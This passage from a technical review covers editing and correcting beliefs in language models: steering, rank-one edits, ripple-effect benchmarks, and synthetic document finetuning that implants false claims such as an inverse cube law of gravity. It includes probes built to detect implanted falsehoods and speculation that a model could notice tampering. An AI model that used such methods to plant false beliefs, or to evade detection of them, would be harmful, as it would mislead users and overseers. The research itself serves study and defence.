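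Probes could read the ideal reasoner's credences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, and were more accurate in the model trained on the ideal reasoner.

To inject a belief, the researchers averaged the model's activity across cases where the evidence strongly supported one preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and blended that average into the model's activity. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model trained on the ideal reasoner scored 77% and the other model scored 52%, where chance is 50%. Random vectors of the same size barely changed the answers.

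Injecting beliefs from the first model into the second raised the second model's score from 52% to 61%. The reverse swap lowered the first model's score from 77% to 61%. Better beliefs therefore explain part of the difference, but the second model still scored lower than the first when both used the first model's beliefs.

The researchers also fed the credences they had read from each model into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the ideal reasoner from 84% to 86% for the first model, and from 69% to 78% for the second, which was trained on true choices. The first model was already using its beliefs about as well as the formula could, so its remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs themselves. The second model had information about the customer that it was not using.

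Injecting a belief at a single position and layer had no effect. Altering the recommendations required changes at 33 positions and eight layers, which suggests that beliefs formed from several pieces of evidence may be harder to edit directly than a fact tied to one name.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to the Scientist AI proposal because its training target came from a Bayesian posterior. However, the task was small enough for a program to calculate that posterior exactly. Qiu and colleagues did find signs that the benefit carried over to other tasks.

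### Steering and the prior

Activation steering changes a network's internal activity while the network processes a query. It counts as a direct edit even though it doesn't change the weights. To find a steering vector for a trait, researchers usually average the activity over prompts that display the trait and subtract the average over prompts that don't. Adding this vector to the network's activity makes the trait stronger.

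Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples in the context and steering act on the same quantity. In log-odds, Bayes' rule adds the prior to the evidence. In their model, context supplies the evidence and steering shifts the prior, so that

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(\neg c\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

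- $c$ is the concept, such as a certain personality, and $x$ is the context.
- $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $a$ is its effect per unit.
- $b$ is the log-odds before any steering or examples.
- $N$ is the number of examples in the context, and $\gamma$ sets how much they count.
- $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones.

The steering term rests on the assumption that the network represents a concept's log-odds along a straight line in its internal activity. Moving a fixed distance along that line then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the context. Independent examples of equal strength would add evidence in proportion to $N$, but earlier experiments had found diminishing returns, so $N$ is raised to the power $1-\alpha$.

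They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of questions about personalities that the model normally rejects, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The prompt contained up to 128 answers that fitted the personality, and the model then had to say whether a new statement was something it would say. They fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the answers at others. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.98 on average.

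The equation also predicts how many examples it takes for the personality to become more likely than not:

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For instance, with $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the predicted crossover point is 36 examples without steering and 16 with steering that adds 2 to the log-odds. Across the experiments, the predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. A similar pattern appeared when the model learned to use swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

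The fit supports the claim that the two effects add in log-odds. It is weaker evidence that the network has a separate prior that steering changes, because anything that adds a constant would fit equally well. Most of the experiments concern which character the model plays rather than facts about the world. The relationship also broke down at high steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

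If the equation holds for factual beliefs, steering can cause double counting. Suppose an operator learns of one ulcer trial and steers the model's credence from 0.10 to 0.57 to reflect it. If a user then supplies the same trial in the context, the credence rises to 0.94, as if there had been two trials. A model given the trial as evidence both times could detect the repetition.

The timing of steering also matters. Li and colleagues steered the estimated bias of a coin by changing the network's activity only once, at the end of a list of tosses. In two models with 8 billion weights, this initially worked as well as real evidence. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the steered effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% for real evidence. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the steered effect. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture,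 the steered effect lasted about as well as real evidence. Steering throughout the query adds a constant offset that new evidence does not remove.

### Ignored, overweighted and badly sourced evidence

Earlier work cited in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that models sometimes keep a memorised answer when the context contradicts it. A passage's position in the context can also affect whether they use it. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports that when supplied documents conflict, the model may choose one without mentioning the conflict, so the user can't see which source it relied on. The layout of the evidence also matters. In the coin experiments by Li and colleagues, new tosses on a separate line changed the models' predictions, but Llama 3.1 8B ignored the same tosses when they continued the original list.

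Some results suggest the opposite. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn true and false data into text in four languages. The texts' faithfulness to the two kinds of data differed by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. This shows that models read input that contradicts their beliefs, but it doesn't show that they learn from it, because a model can repeat a false statement accurately without raising its credence in it.

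Overweighting often comes from treating repeated evidence as independent. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source could reverse that preference. Explicit calculation does not remove the problem. In the system described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a language model estimates how well new evidence fits each hypothesis and a program adds the results in log-odds. This method counts the same evidence more than once if several reports share an origin, so a retrieval store needs the same protection against duplicates as a training set.

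Small models also trust sources they have been told not to trust. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions. The dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average in Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, equivalent to a likelihood ratio above 7. In one piece of reasoning, Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

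They then stated how often the source was right. If a source picks the correct one of four options with probability $r$, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule requires a shift of

$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

The shift towards the suggestion should be zero when the source's stated accuracy $r$ is 0.25, which is chance, and negative below that. Qwen and Gemma both still moved towards the suggestion at 25%, and even when the prompt stated that the source was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased by 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

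A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by 0.44. When Guo and colleagues put hints in a mock retrieved document, a warning not to trust the document weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The models moved away from an answer when told directly in the hint that it was wrong, so an operator may do better to state that a claim is false than to rely on the model to infer this from the source's record.

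Training that rewards agreement could produce this behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on an informative source and an uninformative one, then rewarded it equally for following either. It became much more responsive to the uninformative source, but still responded more to the informative one. They did not test large language models, and they have not established that the same process explains the language models' behaviour.

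Asking a model to rate its sources may not help much. In a small trial reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers raised its score on a truthfulness test only from 85.03 to 85.19.

An operator can't judge evidential updating only by how often new documents change a model's answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends asking the same question with a verified update, with a plausible false update, with insufficient evidence, and with an instruction to answer as if a false document were true. For each version, the operator decides in advance which source should prevail. A model that changes its answer after both the true and the false update has become easier to persuade, and the operator can learn little about how it weighs evidence from its success on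 the true one.

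## Testing whether related beliefs change

A model that gives the corrected answer to one question may still hold many beliefs that depended on the old answer. *Propagation* is the change in those beliefs that should follow from the correction. To test it, the operator needs a list of related questions and has to work out the right answer to each before looking at the model's answers.

### Building a propagation test

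The bridge in the almanac, here called Mill Bridge, is a good example because its target credences are easy to calculate. In this example, an operator has just corrected the bridge's date from 1920 to 1950. Tom Reed was mayor in 1920, and Ann Hart was mayor in 1950.

| Kind of question | Example | Before | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | In what year did workers finish Mill Bridge? | 1920 | 1950 |
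| Reversal | Which bridge did the town build in 1950? | Unknown | Mill Bridge |
| Logical consequence | Did Mill Bridge exist in 1940? | Yes, 0.951 | No |
| Multi-step consequence | Who was mayor when the town built Mill Bridge? | Tom Reed | Ann Hart |
| Probable consequence | Does Mill Bridge have rivets? | Yes, 0.866 | Yes, 0.2 |
| Probable consequence for the source | Is the almanac's next date right? | Yes, 0.951 | Yes, 0.672 |
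| Fact that should stay fixed | Which river does Mill Bridge cross? | The Wend | The Wend |

The last column assumes the model should condition on the new date. If the operator wanted an intervention instead, the credence in the almanac's next date should stay at 0.951.

The date of another local bridge may not work as a fact that should stay fixed. If the model learned that date from the same almanac, its credence in it should fall to 0.672. The river is a safer choice, because the model could have learned it from any map.

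The operator should ask every question both before and after the correction. A model that never learned who was mayor in 1950 can't name Ann Hart after the correction, and that failure wouldn't show whether the correction had propagated. Each question also needs its own conversation, so that the model's earlier answers aren't in its context.

Probability theory sets some of the criteria for passing. If one statement implies another, the credence in the second must be at least as high as the credence in the first. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) uses a looser version called completeness, under which a model that gives a statement high probability should also give high probability to whatever that statement implies. When a conclusion needs two premises, the credence in it must be at least the sum of the credences in the premises,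 minus 1. A model with a credence of 0.95 in the bridge's new date and 0.90 in Ann Hart's term as mayor must therefore have a credence of at least 0.85 that she was mayor when the town built the bridge.

For probable consequences, the operator can compare the actual change in log-odds with the correct change. The credence in rivets should fall from 0.866 to 0.2, a change of −3.25 in log-odds. A model that stops at 0.6 has moved by −1.46, or 45% of the way. A yes-or-no test would score this as a complete failure.

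### An exact answer key

In most tests on real facts, nobody knows the right credences. For their 2024 critique of model editing, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right ones. They took names and properties from Wikidata, a public database, and kept ten relations, which they linked in five pairs. In one pair, a person's likely occupation depends on where they studied. They then generated ten sentences for each of 100,000 facts. At least six of the ten gave the true answer, and the rest could be wrong. Other sentences labelled statements as true or false, or combined them using "and", "or" and "not".

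A transformer with 83 million weights trained on this text from scratch, reading it five times, and learned more than 90% of the facts. A separate Bayesian program worked from the same text by counting. If $n_o$ sentences give the answer $o$ for a certain person and relation, and there are $K$ possible answers, its credence in $o$ is

$$P(o)=\frac{1+n_o}{K+\sum_j n_j}.$$

The 1 comes from a prior that treats every answer as equally likely before any sentences arrive. For a property that depends on another, such as occupation, the program averages over the possible values of the property it depends on:

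$$P(\text{occupation})=\sum_{\text{school}}P(\text{occupation}\mid\text{school})\,P(\text{school}).$$

Suppose there are two schools, and seven of the ten sentences about Ada's education name the architecture school and three name the drama school. The credences are 8/12 and 4/12. If 80% of people from the architecture school become architects and 10% of those from the drama school do, the credence that Ada is an architect is 0.57. (These figures are invented.)

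An edit now adds the claim that Ada went to the drama school. Hase and colleagues treat the edit as a number of extra sentences, and their reported results use the smallest number that brings the credence in the new claim to 0.95. For Ada that takes 148 sentences, since (4 + 148)/(12 + 148) = 0.95. The credence that she is an architect should then be 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135, so the best guess about her occupation changes.

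Each edit to the transformer used a rank-one LoRA correction and 40 training steps on the new sentence. The table covers the edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the transformer's top answer matched the Bayesian program's, and error is the average gap between their probabilities.

| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
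|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited sentence | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Same person, dependent property | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Another person, same property | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another person, dependent property | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The fall from 97% to 1% happened because the right answer changed and the transformer almost never switched to it, not because the transformer forgot anything. For example, one edit moved the writer Grace Stone Coates to a different university, which made "politician" her most likely occupation in this world, but the edited transformer did not predict it.

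The edit did not carry over even to the transformer's judgment of the edited sentence. Hase and colleagues compared the probability the transformer assigned to the new answer with the probability it assigned to "true" when judging the completed sentence. These should be equal, but the average gap grew from 0.38 to 0.53 after editing.

The experiment is limited evidence about larger models because its transformer had memorised its text without learning what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Even before any edit, its probabilities broke the rules for combining them by 0.21 to 0.40 on average. An edit can hardly propagate through logical connections that a model never learned. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

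The answer key is also stricter than it would be in ordinary life. The program calculates its credence about Ada's occupation without using the ten sentences about it, because in this world those sentences are random draws that depend only on her school. Someone who had read ten real records of Ada's work as an architect would still believe them after learning that she had studied drama. A score of 1% on such questions would therefore be a less serious failure for a model of the real world.

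Some of the edits corrected facts that the transformer had failed to learn. In all of these cases, the answers to dependent questions were already right, and 97% stayed right after the edit. Correcting an isolated mistake may therefore need little propagation, because the surrounding beliefs already fit the truth. A model trained on old medical texts needs more, because its beliefs about antibiotics and relapses rest on the same mistake as its belief about ulcers.

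Hase and colleagues did not add the 148 sentences to the text and train a new transformer on the combined text. That experiment would show whether the failure comes from editing or from how this kind of network learns, and would be closer to how an operator would correct a Scientist AI Predictor.

### Ripple effects in pretrained models

Earlier benchmarks tested ordinary language models on consequences that follow with certainty from an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, which tests facts within two steps of the edited one. In the paper's running example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

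- The brother's siblings should now include Prince.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include the brother's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include the brother.
- The edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Prince's sister Tyka Nelson should still be his sister.
- His mother should stay the same.

Weight-editing methods averaged 38% to 66% on these tests, depending on the method, the model and the set of facts. The simplest alternative, a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact, scored highest overall. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points.

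Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in LLaMA and found that the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% of them. It declined to answer in 45%, for instance by calling the matter a mystery, and gave a new wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. When the new fact was supplied in the prompt instead, the model declined in 71% of its failures and gave new wrong answers in only 18%. An operator should record these outcomes separately, because an old answer means the correction didn't reach that belief and a new wrong answer means the correction damaged it.

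RippleEdits scores only the edits that worked, and only on questions the model could answer beforehand. This isolates propagation but makes methods hard to compare. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the number of edits that qualified ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100, depending on the model and method. A method that succeeded on 18 edits and got 80% of their consequences right would score higher than one that succeeded on 99 and got 60% right, but it would be less useful.

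In a later test of Llama 2 7B on 120 RippleEdits cases, Cao and colleagues did not find the same advantage from stating the fact in the prompt. ROME made 99% of the edits, but the model answered only 20% of two-step questions that started from the edited subject and 4% of those that reached it on the second step. With the fact in the prompt instead, the scores were 93%, 6% and 0%, and the model recognised the subject under another name only 5% of the time, although this should be easy when the name to match is in the prompt. The prompt's format may therefore have caused much of the failure, and operators who rely on context should test the exact format they use.

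ROME's scores of 20% and 4% are consistent with how it works. The question about the founder of Paisley Park Records never mentions Prince, so the model may never produce the key that triggers the edit. However, Cohen and colleagues found no such gap in GPT-2, where ROME scored 38% on both kinds of question. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore separates 240 questions that use the edited fact in the first step from 359 that use it in the second, and also tests each step on its own.

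Those questions come from MQuAKE (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of questions that take two to four steps to answer. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly even though it knew every fact they required, so it already had difficulty combining facts. After ROME edits, it could recall 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly.

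When Zhong and colleagues prompted the edited model to reason step by step, its score rose to 19.9%. Written reasoning helps because once the model has written "Rishi Sunak", the name is in its context and it can look up the spouse as a separate fact. Their own method, MeLLo, keeps corrections in an external list instead of changing the weights. It has the model split a question into parts, then checks the draft answer to each part against the list. MeLLo did much better than the weight edits.

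### When ripples help and when they harm

An edit that changes many related facts can also corrupt facts that should have stayed fixed. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on GPT-J with five editing methods. On average, the edits gave the right new value to 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but corrupted 64.7% of those that should have stayed fixed. AlphaEdit corrupted the most (71.2%), although it protects a sample of existing outputs almost completely. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan each edit, corrupted the fewest (54.5%) and had the highest rate of correct changes (68.2%), so a method can reduce corruption without making fewer correct changes.

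ROME's formula helps to explain why the two often go together. For any key $k$, the edit changes the layer's output by

$$\hat Wk-Wk=\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k.$$

The part after $\Lambda$ is a single number that measures how much $k$ overlaps with the edited key. The edit therefore shifts the output for every overlapping key along the same line, regardless of the correct answer for that key. For Mill Bridge, the correct change is different for the date, the mayor and the rivets, and zero for the river.

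The measurements by Huang and colleagues are consistent with this. Facts that should have stayed fixed were damaged more when their keys were close to the edited key or lay in a crowded region. Facts that should have changed did so most often when their keys were moderately close to the edited key, and success could fall when keys were very close but the facts needed different answers. These are correlations across naturally occurring facts, so another property of closely related facts could be responsible.

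The paper's own method plans the new outputs for a whole group of facts together and rejects an edit if the plan looks unlikely to work. In Llama 3 8B, it got 72.1% of logical consequences right and preserved 72.4% of the other facts about the subject, compared with 60.5% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. But every method received a list of related facts to change and facts to keep, so the scores partly reflect how well each method installs consequences it was given, rather than how far the model infers them itself.

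Lists of related facts also miss damage in unexpected places, which is the objection *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) starts from. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) provides a way to find such places by measuring how much a model's internal representations of two facts overlap. Across 11,427 facts, this overlap correlated with ripple effects 62% more strongly on average than an earlier measure based on the similarity of training gradients. An operator could also test the facts whose representations overlap most with that of the corrected fact, whatever their subject, and a random sample of other facts that the model knew before the correction.

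### The same information in context and in training

A fair comparison between context and further training requires giving a model the same information both ways. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. One dataset describes fictional celebrities in sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". In the test, the model sees the description and must supply the name.

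With the whole dataset in context, the model answered almost every question correctly. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, its accuracy was near zero, well below chance. It always chose a name that had followed a description in the training text, and those names were wrong.

The training loss explains much of this. Training on the sentence about Barrington raises the probability of the film after her name, but nothing in the loss raises the probability of her name after the film, and the network may store the two directions separately. When the sentence is in the context, the model can answer in either direction, because attention can match the name or film in the question to the same words in the sentence and pick up the other beside it.

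Correcting the date of Mill Bridge would have the same problem. Fine-tuning on "The town built Mill Bridge in 1950" trains the model to produce the year after the name, so the model may answer "Which bridge did the town build in 1950?" no better than before.

The gap was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built a larger world of 110 categories of animals and objects. The categories were based on real ones but had invented names, so "gruds are abmes" stood for "dogs are mammals". Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals in this world. Other sentences in a connected body of knowledge can support the reversed statement, as "eagles have wings" supports "eagles are a type of bird". When the training text gave only a new category's parent, both methods did poorly at inferring the category's other properties, and context had little advantage.

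They tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model, and not a model that reasons at length before it answers. A model that does could write out a trained fact and then draw consequences from it in context, as GPT-J did to some extent on MQuAKE. The invented words may also have made the context condition harder, since performance on the celebrity questions dropped when nonsense words replaced the names.

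Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a similar gap with more realistic information. They invented 75 news items and wrote 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights answered well when the item was in context but poorly after being fine-tuned on it. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did poorly in both cases, so context helps only when the model can do the reasoning.

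### Training on worked-out consequences

If a model can draw the right inferences in context, an operator can save them and train on them. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence and connect each document with the rest of the dataset. With these inferences added to the training text, the fine-tuned model did nearly as well on the celebrity reversals as the model with the original text in context, and it did better on several other tests.

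As with deductive closure training, the extra text contains only what a model could already infer. After training on it, the model doesn't have to repeat the inference for each question.

Park and colleagues compared three kinds of extra text, all written by the model being trained. Paraphrases of the news did not help, but statements of what it implied helped considerably. Questions and answers worked best. The model wrote questions related to the news, then answered each in a separate conversation with the news in context. Training on these answers without the news almost closed the gap in mathematics and coding for the larger models. The gains were smaller for discoveries, records and world events, where the consequences are less exact.

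The news had to be left out of the training examples. When it came before the questions and answers, the model learned almost nothing, because it could already predict the answers from the context. In the earlier toy model of fine-tuning, a training step moves the log-odds of the right answer by $\eta(1-p)$. If the model gives "28" a probability of 0.25 without the definition and 0.95 with it, including the definition cuts the step from $0.75\eta$ to $0.05\eta$.

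This could also weaken synthetic documents that state a claim in the opening paragraph and draw on it later. An operator could include shorter texts that use a consequence without stating the claim, such as a mayor's biography that mentions the opening of Mill Bridge in 1950. In a related result, Lampinen and colleagues found that splitting documents into separate sentences increased the benefit of training on inferences.

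Training on consequences can make a model worse at using the news when it appears in the context. This happened for a time in most runs by Park and colleagues, although longer training often reversed it. An operator who fine-tunes a model and also supplies documents at query time should test both what the model learned from training and how well it uses the documents.

Both experiments scored answers as right or wrong, so neither shows how to teach a probable consequence. Text that simply states Mill Bridge has no rivets would push the credence that it has them towards 0, when it should be 0.2. The operator could write the uncertainty into the text, or have one in five of the generated documents describe rivets, but would then have to check the resulting credence. The operator must also tell the writing model to reconsider the almanac.

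### A board inside a network

In some networks, changing one internal belief changes the predictions that depend on it. The clearest example comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole position.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the rules or a board, yet only 0.01% of the network's top predictions were illegal. A probe could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activity until the probe classified one square as a different colour.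 They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors after its activity was edited, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without. These boards rule out the possibility that the network was recalling similar games. They also have a clear right answer only if the edit counts as an intervention, because a model cannot condition on a position that has probability zero, but the rules still determine which moves would be legal on it.

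A change at a single layer did not last. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour, apparently by recomputing it from the moves. The researchers had to repeat the change at successive layers before the network stopped reversing it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to make the change. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, not as black or white. Using these categories, they could change a disc's colour by adding one fixed vector at each layer, with 0.10 errors on average, or remove the disc in the same way, with 0.02 errors on average. A linear probe for "black" and "white" had performed poorly, so an editor who uses the wrong concepts may miss a belief that is easy to change.

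Edits propagate here because the network calculates many predictions from one shared board. But it also has other ways to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Perhaps it uses shortcuts when few empty squares remain. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, but if a network has several ways to reach an answer, an edit could change its answers to some questions and not others.

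For most facts, a language model may have no single internal variable that its related answers depend on. If a model calculated its answers about treatment, relapse and contagion from one variable for the cause of ulcers, changing that variable should change them all, but if it learned each answer separately, a single edit would miss most of them. The same applies to a Scientist AI Predictor, which is trained to give explicit probabilities for latent causes. This training might encourage it to build shared variables, but a low training error would not guarantee that its other predictions use them.

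## Testing scrutiny and overall coherence

A model can pass a propagation test and still drop the correction when someone asks it to check its own reasoning. It can also keep the correction but become worse through training at telling true statements from false ones. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from experiments that implant falsehoods, so it is unclear how far each result applies to true corrections.

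### How deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues ran a broad comparison of editing methods. They call a belief deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents ordinary knowledge. They tried to implant 24 false claims, grouped into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
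| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in June 2022 |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariffs within days |

The classes reflect how much a claim conflicts with what the model has learned. The bacterial theory of ulcers would be implausible to a model trained only on pre-1980 medicine, so this correction, though true, might behave like the claims in the first two rows. Claims in the last row have no old belief to replace, but the unedited model often favoured the false version because the real events were surprising.

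The main experiments again used Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most persuasive one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the imagined world into single-sentence edits. For SDF, they used the standard procedure.

Three tests checked whether the model used a claim without being asked about it. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F, it had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Prompting and SDF did well on most claims outside the egregious class, and AlphaEdit did badly throughout. One SDF model's belief in the inverse cube law affected its estimate of the chance of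 finding planets around other stars.

The methods differed more clearly when the researchers challenged the model's beliefs. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. SDF beliefs mostly survived, except for some egregious ones, while prompted beliefs often collapsed. One false claim was that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights, which they actually rejected. After the warning about false fine-tuning, the SDF model still reported that the amendment had won 52–48, while the prompted model returned to the true result.

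The collapse of prompted beliefs counts less against putting evidence in the context than it may seem. The prompts asserted falsehoods, so it was sensible for the model to return, after a warning, to what it had learned from many sources. A prompt containing genuine trial reports might hold up better, but this experiment did not test one.

AlphaEdit was also tested on a harder task than it was designed for. Its edits link one subject to one object, but these claims came as several paragraphs. A short edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and a longer one mixes the extra words into the subject's key. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using AlphaEdit for complicated corrections than against using it to change a single date. SDF also had an advantage because Slocum and colleagues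 had developed their version of it on this same model.

### Pretence, contradictions and longer reasoning

A model might act as if a claim were true without believing it. To see what this looks like, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that each claim was true. It did well on plain questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers. It also gave up many claims when a wrong answer would have caused real harm, whereas the SDF models kept the subtle claims and those about earlier events much more often. Plain questions therefore can't distinguish pretence from belief, so an operator should include questions where a wrong answer would cause harm.

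Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or telling it to think for a full working day. None of the four methods consistently weakened the beliefs. In one case, Qwen's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. Its reasoning switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth when the implanted claim was egregious and towards the falsehood when it was plausible. The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens, which is short for a current reasoning model, because Qwen's output became repetitive beyond that. The researchers suspect that training has not rewarded models for questioning their own beliefs.

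A model can score well on these tests even though it has become less coherent. When the researchers pointed out facts about the world that contradicted an implanted claim, SDF models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and kept both beliefs. The test counts this as robustness, but a coherent reasoner would have lowered its credence in at least one of the beliefs. An operator checking a true correction should test that bad arguments against it fail and that good ones have some effect.

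Results also varied between tests of the same belief. The model with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Telling a model that another model had written the text sometimes made it better at finding the error. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, which repeats some of the earlier SDF experiments, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and that measurement is therefore the main difficulty in changing them. On that view, an operator should report which tests a correction passed rather than combine the results into one score.

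### Why two truth probes can disagree

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about companies, artists, plants and other ordinary subjects. They applied it to the implanted claims and counted how often it classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Prompting and SDF scored highly outside the egregious class. Prompted beliefs passed even though the model often abandoned them when challenged, so passing a standard probe does not show that a belief will last.

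They also built an adversarial probe, which is trained on implanted claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 that they had not implanted. They held out each of these 60 subjects in turn, trained the probe to separate true from false on the other 59, and tested it on the one left out. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the SDF claims, it missed all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

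A simplified example shows how the two probes can classify the same statement differently. Suppose two numbers, $x$ and $y$, describe the model's internal activity for each statement, and each probe classifies a statement as true if it gives that statement a positive score.

| Statement | $(x, y)$ | Standard probe, $x$ | Adversarial probe, $x-2y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
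| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Implanted falsehood | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The standard probe is trained only on the first two rows, where $y$ is always 0, so it doesn't learn to use $y$. The adversarial probe is also trained on implanted falsehoods on other subjects and learns to identify them from $y$.

But $y$ could represent any feature that implanted falsehoods have and implanted truths lack, not necessarily the model's disbelief. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and SDF models often produced the implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits internal activity into many simpler parts, to break an adversarial probe down into recognisable features. Some features responded to false statements and conspiracy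 theories, while others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal rather than unusual. The probe may therefore have been detecting the tone of the documents as well as their falsity.

The researchers included implanted truths to stop the probe from just recognising synthetic training. When they left these out, the probe caught more of the claims about earlier events. A capable model could in principle use the same traces to infer that somebody had tampered with a belief. One could test this by removing those traces from the model's activity and seeing whether its answers change.

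When the probe misses a claim, the result is equally hard to interpret. The probe tested for a single linear pattern in one layer of a small model, so the claim could still differ from ordinary knowledge in other patterns or layers.

### Whether truths and falsehoods stay apart

Probes can also test beliefs unrelated to the correction. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a small experiment that used SDF to implant three egregious claims in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. A probe then scored 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games", on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores for the larger model.

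| Further training | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False: how to bake cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
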